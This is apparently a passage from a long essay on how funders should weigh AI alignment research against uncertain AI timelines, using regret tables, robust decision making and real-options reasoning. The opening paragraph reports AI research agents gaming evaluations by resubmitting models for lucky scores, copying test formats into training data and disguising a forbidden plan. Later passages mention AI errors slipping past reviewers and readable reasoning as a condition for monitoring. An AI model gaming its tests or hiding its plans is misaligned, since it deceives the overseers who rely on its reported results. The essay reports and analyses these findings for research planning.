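Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, the agent copied the format of the tests into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they caution that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

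### Whether human groundwork helped

Nesov's argument depends both on AI systems being capable researchers and on human groundwork improving their work. The two experiments give mixed evidence on whether such groundwork helps.

In April, agents scored more than four times the human baseline when each started from a different, deliberately vague direction. Without one, they soon settled on similar ideas and scored almost three times the baseline. In August, however, 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's specific idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose for themselves.

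All the agents in August had first read a survey of published research on their problem, so the comparison shows only that one extra idea added little beyond that research. When the researchers removed the survey in a single trial on flattery, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. One trial is weak evidence, but it is plausible that earlier work helps AI researchers even if another eight hours of human thought does not.

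This is encouraging for a research field that builds up a literature, but less so for a funder who hopes that one mathematician's notes will guide the AI. The evidence also comes from problems with a clear score, where agents can discover for themselves which ideas work. Human direction should matter more without such a score, although neither experiment tested that.

### Problems that are hard to check

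AI's success in mathematics is a better guide to some parts of alignment theory than to others. In its launch post, Resolution cited the recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, as a sign that models could now do mathematical research. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, even if the system that produced it works very differently from a human mind.

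Alignment theory also involves steps that no proof can check. Somebody has to define what it means for a system to be aligned and judge whether a theorem's assumptions hold for the networks that companies train. An AI might correctly prove in a week that a certain training method produces honest systems, but the proof would not make anyone safer if it relied on an assumption that no real network satisfies. Resolution itself suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

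*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could lead to disaster even if the AI systems are not secretly working against people. Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper, which is one of the most detailed critiques of Resolution's approach. It calls a task crisp if experts can agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if there is no clear standard. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgment is also systematically wrong.

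One such task is deciding how much a test on a weak or restricted model reveals about a powerful one in real-world use. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may all share the same mistake. People make errors on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and some of their mistakes will be unfamiliar to reviewers. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for.

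In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments showed they were wrong. In alignment, people might discover the error only after releasing a dangerous system.

The formula for handoff counts a failure as worth zero, but a convincing false theory could do harm if it persuaded a company to release a system that it would otherwise have held back. If there is a 20% chance of a useful theory and a 10% chance of a false one that does as much harm as the useful one would do good, the effective value of *q* is 0.1, not 0.2.

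People disagree about how long AI will remain poor at fuzzy work. Irving thinks AI's progress on this work is not years behind its progress on checkable work, because companies keep collecting training data on tasks slightly harder to check than the last ones. He told 80,000 Hours that he wished he had a graph of this progress but knew of none. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that the gap had not closed by November. Even a one-year lag could be too long for Nesov's plan if the first systems to automate AI research build much stronger successors within that year.

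### Objections and replies

Some commenters on Nesov's post doubted that AI companies would give scarce computing power to research their leaders did not respect. Another replied that outside researchers could run the work themselves as long as even one leading company kept selling access to its models. The April experiment supports this reply, because a small nonprofit could afford its $18,000 cost. The plan would fail if companies stopped selling their best models, perhaps because those models were too useful for cyberattacks. If progress sped up enough, outside researchers who were 90 days behind could be using a far weaker model. Resolution hopes that strong security will persuade companies to share restricted models, and that a large budget will cover the computing. A lone theorist lacks both the security and the budget, and so has more reason to make the work credible to people who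 have them.

Critics also say that the AI doing the research would be untrustworthy. This is less of a problem where people can check the work without trusting the AI, as with a proof. Where they can't, distrust makes human direction more valuable, as Nesov says, but if the AI is too untrustworthy, people could not safely use its research at all. Using more agents may not help, since another study listed by Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

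A mistaken human theory could also mislead the AI. The August agents stayed close to the published literature, and 98% of their methods for reducing flattery relied on one existing approach. On two other faults, though, they switched to a different kind of training once it scored better. A theory of goals has no running score to prompt such a switch, so people who give an AI such a theory should include rival theories and state what evidence would count against their own.

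The most practical objection is that time spent on theory can't be spent on monitoring or policy. The experiments weaken this objection for some kinds of near-term work. The agents in August cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150, so improving a model's score on an existing test may soon be a poor use of an expert's time. Experts could then work on theory, but they could also design better tests, improve security or advise governments. The funder still has to compare theory with the best of these alternatives.

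One commenter suspected motivated reasoning, since the argument tells theorists to carry on with what they already enjoy. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and a funder can test for it. A theorist who seriously plans to hand work off to AI should be working differently, by writing for an AI reader, stating problems so that others can check the answers, and leaving aside whatever AI will soon do easily. If a proposal would look the same without any mention of AI finishing the work, the funder should judge it as an ordinary ten-year project.

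## The case for plans that hold up in many futures

Near-term work, long-term work and work that AI systems would finish are each the best choice in some futures and a poor choice in others. A funder who can't tell which future is coming might prefer a robust plan, one that does acceptably in most futures. David Manheim, commenting on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, complained that people seem to treat the outcome they find most likely as certain, instead of keeping several in mind.

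Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the possible futures are or how their own actions will affect what happens. Most methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty come from outside AI.

### Regret in two futures

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed one of the oldest of these methods, minimax regret, in 1951. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. Without using probabilities, the planner finds each choice's largest regret in any future, then picks the choice with the smallest one.

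Suppose AI arrives either early or late, and a research field can put all its effort into near-term work, all into long-term work, or half into each. The units of value are arbitrary.

| Plan | Value if early | Value if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All near-term | 10 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| All long-term | 0 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Even mix | 7 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

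The mix has the smallest maximum regret because it is never more than 3 units behind the best plan in either future, though it is the best in neither.

Somebody who maximises expected value needs to estimate *p*, the chance of early arrival. The expected values are 4 + 6*p* for near-term work, 12 − 12*p* for long-term work and 9 − 2*p* for the mix. The mix is best when *p* is between 30% and 62.5%, long-term work is best below that range, and near-term work is best above it. If "early" means within five years, Ord's estimate of *p* is 20%, so putting everything into long-term work is best. The November forecasts, with the hazard falling to 10% a year after 2027, put *p* between 57% and 77%. The mix is best at the lower end of that range and near-term work at the upper end.

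The mix does so well because the table assumes diminishing returns. For example, half the near-term effort achieves more than half of what all of it would, which is what would happen if funders paid for the best projects first. Without diminishing returns, the mix would yield 5 if AI came early and 8 if it came late, halfway between the other two plans. Its expected value, 8 − 3*p*, would then always be the average of theirs, so one of the pure plans would beat it at every probability except *p* = 44.4%, where all three would tie.

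The mix is still the minimax-regret choice in this second case, with a largest regret of 5. If the field could divide its effort in any proportion, the minimax-regret split would be about 56% near-term work, whether the chance of early arrival was 5% or 95%. At 5%, that split has an expected value of about 7.5, compared with 11.4 for putting everything into long-term work.

### Whether regret is a good guide

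Ord thinks people who want to do the most good should not choose the plan they would regret least. In his July 2026 interview with Wiblin (80,000 Hours, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, full transcript), he imagines spending three and a half years on another book, only for transformative AI to arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel terrible, but the book could still have been the right choice. He says no textbook on rationality tells people to decide by whether they might end up feeling like "a chump".

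The emotion Ord describes favours quick projects, because people are pained by an abandoned manuscript but easily forget a book that nobody started. Savage's regret doesn't have this bias, because it counts both the loss from neglecting long-term work (8 in the table) and the loss from a project that finishes too late (10). But Ord's objection still applies to Savage's rule when returns don't diminish, because the rule then gives up expected value at almost every probability.

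In *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, Howard argues that people facing medical decisions can rationally take into account the regret they will feel if they choose one of the options. In those cases, the person who chooses usually has to live with the regret. Such feelings may also matter to a researcher planning a career, but a funder's own feelings are a poor reason to change a grant meant to protect other people.

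People who favour robust plans have a better reply, which is that nobody knows *p*. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026). They rated trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and predictions of specific dates as weak ones. They also cited an analysis of 95 older AI predictions, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed. The reviewers would use forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, just as defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

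A funder can account for both points by using a range of probabilities. The next table shows how far each plan's expected value falls below that of the best pure plan or the original mix, whichever is higher, if the chance of early arrival is 20% or 77%.

| Plan | Shortfall at 20% | Shortfall at 77% |
|---|---|---|
| All near-term | 4.4 | 0 |
| All long-term | 0 | 5.9 |
| Mix with diminishing returns | 1.0 | 1.2 |
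| Mix without diminishing returns | 2.2 | 2.9 |

With diminishing returns, the mix gives up little value even if the funder's probability is badly wrong. Without them it gives up more, though it still limits the worst error. Someone who thinks the two probabilities equally credible can average them to get 48.5%. At that figure, near-term work is worth 6.9 and the mix without diminishing returns is worth 6.5, so expected value again favours a pure plan. The case for robustness therefore depends on refusing to put even rough weights on the forecasts. That refusal seems too strict when forecasts carry some information, but weights that are little more than guesses are a weak reason to give up a mix that loses so little.

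The statistician Herman Chernoff identified another flaw in minimax regret in 1954, which is that adding an option the rule rejects can change which of the others it recommends. Suppose somebody adds an emergency programme to the original table, worth 18 if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late. The best possible result in the early future rises from 10 to 18, so the mix's largest regret rises to 11, compared with 8 for near-term work and 12 for the emergency programme. The field would therefore switch from the mix to near-term work because of a programme it isn't going to fund. Anyone using the rule has to choose carefully which options to list.

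They also have to be clear about whose plan it is. The table describes a whole field, which a single funder rarely controls. If a funder has a tenth of the money and everyone else puts 60% into near-term work, the closest the funder can bring the field to an even split is 54% near-term, by giving everything to long-term work. A mix across the field doesn't require every grant or career to combine both kinds of work, and Ord tells people with an unusually good long-term opportunity to keep pursuing it.

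### Testing plans in simulated futures

Two possible futures are too few for a real decision. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, working at RAND, developed a method called robust decision making that can handle thousands, and described it in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. In outline, it works like this:

1. Planners list the plans they could adopt, the facts they are unsure of, and what would count as success.
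2. They build a computer model that works out how each plan performs under a given combination of those facts, and run it on many combinations.
3. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They change the plan to cope with those conditions and run the model again.

The funder can do a small version of this analysis by hand. Suppose there are three open questions: whether AI arrives early or late, whether models keep writing out their reasoning in a readable form, and whether AI systems will be able to finish the alignment theory. Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight possible futures. The monitoring tool works only if the reasoning stays readable. The theory is ready in time only if AI arrives late or AI systems can finish it. A plan fails in a given future if nothing it funded works there.

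| Plan | Futures in which it fails | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool alone | 4 of 8 | Reasoning is unreadable |
| Theory alone | 2 of 8 | AI arrives early and can't finish the theory |
| Both | 1 of 8 | AI arrives early, can't finish the theory, and its reasoning is unreadable |

The funder can now look for work that would help in the one future where both fail. Probes of a model's internal activity might help, since they don't depend on readable reasoning.

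The counts are not probabilities, and the one bad future could be the most likely of the eight. Forecasts become useful here, because planners can ask how likely that future would have to be to justify paying for the probes. That question is easier to answer than exactly when transformative AI will arrive. With the regret table, planners can similarly ask whether the chance of early arrival is between 30% and 62.5%.

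*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal to bring exploratory modeling to AI governance, explains the method with the board game Othello. A player would do better to test simple strategies on billions of games than to plan the whole game around the opponent's most likely moves, because the first unexpected move would ruin that plan. In these tests, turning over as many pieces as possible does terribly. Keeping as many moves available as possible does fairly well but fails in some situations, such as the endgame, so the player can use that strategy from the start and prepare a different one for the endgame.

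The same proposal uses a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, to show why planners need to consider so many futures. China might block chip exports, block the supplies that chipmakers need, or invade. The proposal describes four things that could happen to the factories, and three preparations that the United States may or may not have made, such as stockpiling chips. Together these give 3 × 4 × 2³ = 96 combinations, without counting other governments or the state of AI. Planners can use a search procedure called the Patient Rule Induction Method to find the combinations in which a policy tends to fail.

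The method can only test futures that the model can produce. The proposal gives the example of OpenAI's founding, which surprised people who had spent years debating whether anyone could keep a powerful AI safely confined, because the company did not seem to intend to try. A simulation built by those people would probably have omitted that possibility. If many organisations relied on one model, they would all miss the same possibilities, whereas today some might happen to be prepared for an event that others missed.

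Researchers have written about applying these methods to AI strategy more than they have applied them. An earlier essay, *Rebooting AI governance*, recommended them, and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the standard literature, including a 2025 application to British nuclear power. RAND's *Adaptive Engagement for Undergoverned Spaces* argued more generally that American security agencies should focus on robustness and decision support instead of forecasting. But the 2026 proposal found nobody doing this kind of computer modelling for AI governance.

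Current work at RAND relies more on judgment. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their strategy does not aim to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down. Girven describes Infinite Potential, a set of simulated AI crises in which officials and experts can find the weak points in their plans. Such exercises can reveal possibilities that a modeller would miss, but a few dozen sessions cannot cover as many combinations as a computer can.

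### When nobody knows whether an action helps

All of these methods need somebody to judge how good each plan would be in each future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explained in *Cluelessness* (2016) why this may be impossible. Almost any action has distant effects that nobody can foresee. People can often ignore these effects because they have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. The problem is harder when people have specific reasons to expect large effects, both good and bad, and no way to weigh them against each other.

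Some alignment research makes AI safer but may also help companies build more powerful AI sooner. A funder who can't tell which effect is larger doesn't know whether the research's net value is positive or negative. Minimax regret can't help, because every regret is a difference between two such values. The funder can still prefer work with fewer harmful side effects, such as better protection against the theft of model weights, which gives companies little help in building stronger models.

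### Plans with switch points

A plan can also cope with many futures by changing as people learn which one they are in. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues published a method for this, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which they had developed for Dutch water management. Planners ask under what conditions each measure would stop being good enough. A dyke, for example, protects a town until the water rises past a certain level. The planners then map the measures they could switch to before that happens, and which later measures each choice would rule out.

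They also choose signposts to keep measuring and, for each one, a switch point, the value at which people should act. For the monitoring tool, a natural signpost is how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. If a replacement takes a year to build, the switch point has to come at least a year before models can do enough unwritten reasoning to defeat the tool.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two switch points for AI planning in general: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either, they write, should make people revise plans that assume AI will take a long time. The first may be close. If METR's trend continues from the 27 hours of November 2026, public models will reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, around May 2027. (METR's measure requires success only half the time, so dependable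 completion would come later.)

A signpost can also be wrong. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 40%, and a signpost would trigger in 90% of early futures and 30% of late ones. If it triggers, the chance of early arrival rises to 67%, and near-term work is the better choice under the original table. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 9%, and long-term work is better. But if the signpost would instead trigger in 80% of late futures, seeing it trigger would raise the chance to only 43%, which is not enough to change the plan.

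Good signposts may be hard to find in AI because companies keep the best evidence private, as Anthropic did with much of what it showed METR. According to the 2026 modelling proposal, a signpost may trigger only when it is already time to act if secrecy is strong. Sarma and colleagues consider yearly assessments too slow if transformative AI might arrive this decade. They want companies to use a common standard to track how much of their own research AI is doing. But they expect individual companies to hesitate because the figures could attract regulators or help competitors.

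Some work has to begin before any signpost triggers. In Ord's volcano comparison, the town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, because it can't build them after the first warning. Similarly, a funder with an adaptive plan can't wait for forecasts to improve before starting on a theory that takes five years to develop, although it may be able to start with a small first stage.

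Ord suggests listing everything people would wish they had started if AI turned out to be 10 or 15 years away. One candidate is Yoshua Bengio's search for a different way to build AI, with much stronger assurance of safety. Governments might want a treaty to delay superintelligence, and Ord thinks they would be more willing to sign one if a safer route to the benefits of AI already looked credible. The project could therefore be valuable before it produces a finished system.

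### The claim that timelines barely matter

If the best plan were the same for almost every AGI arrival date, funders could stop arguing about timelines. The essay *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* estimates that people had spent at least dozens of person-years on the question, and perhaps hundreds or thousands. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) made the argument for such a plan most directly in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*.

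Wentworth estimated that a competent team could implement, test and deploy the best available alignment idea within about 18 months, and probably within six months. If powerful AI is further away than that, researchers should be looking for better ideas, through theory or experiments, and it hardly matters whether they have ten years or a hundred. For recruitment, the threshold is longer, and a field should hire experienced people who can contribute now if powerful AI is less than about five years away, but otherwise invest in brilliant beginners who need three to five years of study.

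The argument depends on how soon research starts to pay off. The table shows survival probabilities at a constant yearly hazard.

| Median arrival | 18-month project | 5-year project | 10-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 5 years | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 years | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 30 years | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 100 years | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

As Wentworth says, the difference between medians of 10 and 100 years is small for an 18-month project. For a ten-year project, the longer median raises the survival probability from 0.50 to 0.93.

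A commenter called sudo raised this problem, citing the definition of agency as an example of work that might become useful only after a long time. Wentworth replied that important foundational progress mostly comes from solving problems that block many different approaches at once. Solving one helps several approaches straight away, so the research produces benefits along the way. His own work on abstraction began as agent foundations but might also help people interpret today's models. He was sceptical of foundational work that didn't address such a shared problem.

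This is good advice for choosing robust projects, whether or not timelines matter. The mathematician in the funder's example could begin with whichever of the four problems other researchers also need to solve. The advice is less convincing as a description of all worthwhile research, because a theory may need all four answers before anyone can use it. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a reply to Wentworth, accepts both of his thresholds but points out that AI might be as little as five years away. Mentoring, and research that needs many years of sequential work, would then be worth less.

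Other commenters thought the date AI arrives affects which problems are worth solving. Daniel Paleka argued that if AI comes within ten years, the first dangerous models will probably resemble current ones, whereas methods for understanding current models might fail completely on a later design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal, but wanted people to investigate it directly instead of inferring it from dates. Adam Jermyn replied that dates provide extra information. For example, if humanity lost the ability to make chips, AI would take longer, giving people time to invent other designs.

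Another commenter, jacob_cannell, compared AI to powered flight. Scientists had worked out the basics of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers began testing aircraft, so by then it was too late to influence the invention through theory. If AI is less than ten years away, most of the theory behind it already exists, and if it is less than five years away, a researcher may do better to become an engineer. The comparison is a reason to doubt that theory begun now will shape the first transformative systems, though such theory might still help people control later ones.

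A more modest version of Wentworth's claim holds up better. *Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance* argues that it was useful to establish that advanced AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2050, but much less useful to decide whether that chance was one third or two thirds. The original regret table supports this. A funder who always chose the mix would lose nothing if the chance of early arrival was one third, and about 0.3 units if it was two thirds. Without diminishing returns, those losses would be 1 and 2 units, so the precise probability would matter more.

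In 2022, Wentworth said most forecasters were very confident that AI would not take off within 18 months, but Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Under Wentworth's rule, anyone who agrees with them should move effort from looking for better ideas to putting the best current ones into practice. Ord's estimate of a 20% chance over five years, spread evenly, gives only about a 6.5% chance over the next 18 months, which would leave most researchers free to keep looking for better ideas.

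## When a small first stage beats full commitment or waiting

So far the funder could only accept or reject the mathematician's long programme. In practice, a funder could also pay for the first year and decide about the rest afterwards, or ask the mathematician to reapply next year. Economists call the right, without an obligation, to start, expand, delay or abandon a project a real option. Real-options theory provides methods for calculating what such a right is worth.

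### The cost of deciding too soon

Much of the theory began with conservation. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) analyzes when to develop wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Developers who wait can still build later, but nobody can restore the wilderness once they have built. If people will soon know more about what the land is worth, building today gives up the chance to use that knowledge.

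Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduced the problem to two periods. The owner decides now whether to develop. If the land is still wild in the second period, the owner decides again, by then knowing what each use is worth. A careless analyst would replace the unknown future benefits with their averages and pick the use with the higher average. A careful one would find the best choice in each possible case and then average the results. The careful figure can never be the lower one:

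**average of the best choices ≥ best of the average choices**

Environmental economists call the gap between the two quasi-option value. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It matters even to a funder who cares only about expected value, because it does not depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used the careless method.

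Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same idea in their 1994 book on business investment, *Investment Under Uncertainty*. One of their examples is a factory that makes one widget per period forever. Suppose it costs $1,000 to build and a widget sells for $100 this year. From next year the price will be either $150 or $50 permanently, with even odds. At a discount rate of 10%, a factory built today is worth $1,100, so under the usual rule the firm would build it for an expected gain of $100. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected gain is worth about $295 today.

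Fisher showed that the two theories have the same mathematical form. Waiting has value only because the firm learns something, and the information has value only because the firm is still free to act on it. The correct rule is therefore stricter than asking whether benefits exceed costs:

**start now only if starting now is worth more than keeping the choice open**

The stricter rule makes a difference only when the cost is sunk, the payoff is uncertain, and the decision maker can learn something before deciding. A grant for mathematics easily meets the first two conditions, because the funder can't recover a year of salaries and nobody knows whether AI will leave time to use the result. Whether it meets the third is much less clear.

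### The programme in three versions

Suppose the whole programme costs 10 units. It yields 30 units if transformative AI arrives late enough for people to use the theory, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of that is 40% and the funder commits to the whole programme now, the expected gain is 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2 units.

Now suppose the funder will learn within a year whether AI will arrive early or late. Waiting saves the whole cost if AI will arrive early, but it delays the theory. If *k* is the share of the payoff left after the delay, waiting is worth 0.4 × (30*k* − 10), which is better than starting now if *k* is above 0.5. At *k* = 0.8, waiting is worth 5.6.

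The funder could instead spend 2 now on a first stage that keeps the programme on schedule, and the remaining 8 only if it learns that AI will not arrive early. The full programme costs the same as before, but the funder saves 8 if AI arrives early.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to everything now | 0.4 × 30 − 10 | 2 |
| Wait a year, with *k* = 0.8 | 0.4 × (24 − 10) | 5.6 |
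| Pay for a first stage, then decide | 0.4 × (30 − 8) − 2 | 6.8 |

The first stage does best here because it costs only 2 units and waiting would lose a fair share of the payoff. If waiting preserved more than 90% of the payoff, it would do better than the first stage, because the funder would not have to risk the 2 units.

A delay does more harm when more of the work has to be done in sequence. The mathematician's four problems take eight years in sequence. If "late" means that AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between eight and 13 years from now, a programme that starts today will always finish before AI arrives. One that starts a year later will finish too late in a fifth of cases, so *k* is 0.8. If "late" means between eight and 18 years, *k* is 0.9. If a programme can make up the lost year by hiring more people, *k* is close to 1, apart from the extra cost, and there is much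 less reason to start early.

The first stage has to include the work that everything else depends on. If the funder spent 2 units on an office and a website but delayed work on the first problem, it would still lose the year. Even a first stage that kept 90% of the payoff would only match waiting in this example.

The best plan also depends on the chance of late arrival. The next table uses a five-year project's survival probabilities from Ord's estimate and three versions of the November forecasts, under the same assumption that the funder learns the answer within a year.

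| Forecast | Chance of late arrival | Commit now | Wait, *k* = 0.8 | First stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 80% | 14.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 |
| 35% before 2028, then 10% a year | 43% | 2.9 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 65% before 2028, then 10% a year | 23% | −3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 65% before 2028, same rate afterwards | 1% | −9.7 | 0.1 | −1.8 |

On Ord's figures, the funder would lose more by waiting than by committing fully. Below 25%, waiting is better than funding the first stage, because the funder will probably have to abandon whatever it starts. At 23%, the first stage is still worth funding and is almost as good as waiting, but full commitment is not worthwhile.

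If waiting isn't possible, perhaps because the mathematician will take another job, the first stage is worth paying for at any chance above 9%, while committing to the whole programme is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 33%. A funder could therefore be right to pay for the first stage of a programme that it would refuse to fund in full and doesn't expect to finish. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) builds a general model from this kind of choice. A sponsor who can review a project at any point has to allow for those later reviews when deciding whether to pay for the next step.

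### An option that can expire

In most business examples, the firm can wait as long as it likes. But the funder's option to start the theory becomes worthless or nearly worthless when transformative AI arrives, and nobody knows when that will be.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out what an unknown expiry date does to the decision. Their opening example is a canal through the Everglades, the Florida wetland, where the damage would be permanent. In their model the value of a project goes up and down at random, and an investor can pay a fixed cost at any time to receive whatever the project is then worth. Investing as soon as value exceeds cost would be a mistake, because an investor who holds on can still profit if the value rises and can walk away if it falls. The investor should wait until value has reached a certain multiple of cost. If the value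 has no tendency to rise or fall, the rule is:

**multiple = *e* ÷ (*e* − 1), where *e* × (*e* − 1) = 2 × discount rate ÷ variance**

Here *e* is the solution greater than 1, and the variance measures how much the project's value varies from year to year. When the discount rate and the variance are both 0.02, *e* is 2, so the project must be worth twice its cost. In 1986 McDonald and Siegel published a version for risk-averse investors with diversified holdings, and again found that under reasonable assumptions the benefits might have to be twice the cost.

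They then supposed that the project's value might suddenly drop to zero, for example because a rival had brought out a better product. The yearly rate of such a drop adds to the discount rate. For the funder, that rate is the hazard of transformative AI. The table applies the formula with a discount rate of 0.02 and the two hazards used earlier. A swing of 14% a year corresponds to a variance of 0.02, and a swing of 50% to 0.25.

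| Chance that AI arrives | Multiple needed, value swings by about 14% a year | Multiple needed, value swings by about 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| 20% within five years | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 20% a year | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A nearer deadline lowers the multiple, since an option that may soon expire is less worth holding. Greater swings in value raise it. Funders who expect AI soon may face both at once, because forecasts have been moving a lot. Somebody who switched from Ord's estimate to the mildest of the November cases would cut the value of a five-year project almost in half overnight, and a yearly swing of 50% is then not far-fetched. (Value here already allows for the chance that the project finishes too late.)

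The formula assumes that the sudden drop to zero is unrelated to the ordinary ups and downs in value. That assumption fails for AI, because news of faster progress than expected makes a long project less valuable and also makes the option more likely to expire soon. The multiples are therefore only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

The investor in this model also starts receiving benefits as soon as they pay, whereas theoretical research takes years to produce them. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* examines such delays by adapting a 1996 model by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange. When a project is quick to build, more uncertainty makes firms invest less, as in the standard theory. When it takes long enough, investment rises with uncertainty up to a point, then falls. A firm that needs six years to build a copper mine can't wait for prices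 to rise and still catch the boom, so it may do better to start building beforehand, especially if it can abandon the work.

The monitoring tool, which takes a year to build, is closer to the first kind of project, so the funder can often wait to see what AI agents look like before building it. The theory is more like the mine, so the advice to "wait until we know more" may not suit it.

### What a year can teach

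The numbers for waiting and for the first stage are based on the assumption that news comes within a year and is always right. The next table shows the results if the news is sometimes wrong, with the chance of late arrival back at 40%. The funder follows the news only when doing so has a higher expected value than ignoring it.

| How often the news is right | Commit now | Wait, *k* = 0.8 | First stage |
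|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 80% | 2 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 70% | 2 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |

With news that is right 80% of the time, the first stage still gains about twice as much as full commitment. At 60%, that advantage disappears. If the funder learns nothing, a year's delay makes the programme worth slightly less than it costs, so a funder who waits will never start it. Even if delay did no harm, waiting would only be as good as starting now.

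If Ord is right that the uncertainty will last until transformative AI is almost here, funders are near the bottom of the table. One reason to believe this is that no single event would show that AI will arrive late, and each year without it is only weak evidence. Suppose a funder thinks the annual hazard is equally likely to be 20% or about 4.4%. After a year without transformative AI, the probability of the higher hazard should fall only from 50% to 46%. After five such years it should still be 29%, and by then the mathematician could have solved the first two problems and half of the third.

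Funders can learn more from evidence such as measurements of how much AI speeds up research than from the passing of time alone. The METR report on Anthropic moved several forecasts by a year or more within weeks, so funders can learn something in a year. But the report's news was that AI might transform research in 2027. Funders could still use it to stop spending on a slow programme, but it came far too late for them to start one. Evidence in favour of slow projects would have to be different, such as a long stall in the growth of time horizons or a treaty that governments were clearly enforcing.

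A funder can also learn things from a first stage that they can't learn by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Research often doesn't fit that assumption, because people find out whether an approach works by trying it.

Suppose the theory's payoff of 30 is an average. The approach has an even chance of working, in which case the theory yields 60 if AI arrives late, and otherwise it yields nothing. If a first stage costing 2 shows whether the approach works, the funder can spend the other 8 only if it does. The plan is then worth 0.5 × (0.4 × 60 − 8) − 2 = 6 if the funder learns nothing more about when AI will arrive, and 8.4 if the funder learns that too. Waiting a year would not show whether the approach works.

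It is optimistic to expect a fifth of the budget to settle whether a theory will work, but the chance of finding out early is a better reason to stage grants than the hope that forecasts will soon improve. The mathematician could use the first stage to test the assumption most likely to make the programme fail, on the simplest neural network in which that assumption might not hold. A funder with many such programmes must also decide how much to spend on trying each one, which mathematicians call a bandit problem.

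### Researchers who can't be paused

A factory site will still be there if a firm delays building, but mathematicians need an income and may accept other offers while a funder waits. A funder who ignores this will overestimate the value of flexibility.

In the original example, the first stage is worth 1.2 units more than waiting. That margin disappears if winding the project down after bad news costs 2 units, perhaps in notice pay and help finding new posts. It also disappears if stopping for a review adds 3 units to the cost of finishing, because half the team has left and replacements need training. The first stage's margin over full commitment is 4.8 units, which would disappear if winding down cost 8 units or the review added 12 to the cost of finishing.

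Waiting has a similar problem, since a rejected applicant may no longer be available in a year. If there is a one-in-four chance that the mathematician has gone into banking by then and nobody can take over, waiting is worth 4.2 instead of 5.6.

A review after one year can also change the research, because someone whose salary depends on it has good reason to choose a question that will produce a paper by then. The long programme may then turn into a series of short ones. The funder could reduce this risk by stating at the start what would end the grant. If the grant will stop when the central assumption fails on small networks, the mathematician has a reason to test that assumption, rather than to look busy for a general review of progress. Coefficient Giving's conditional $52 million for Resolution has a similar advantage, because it depends on hiring and computing needs that both sides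 can observe.

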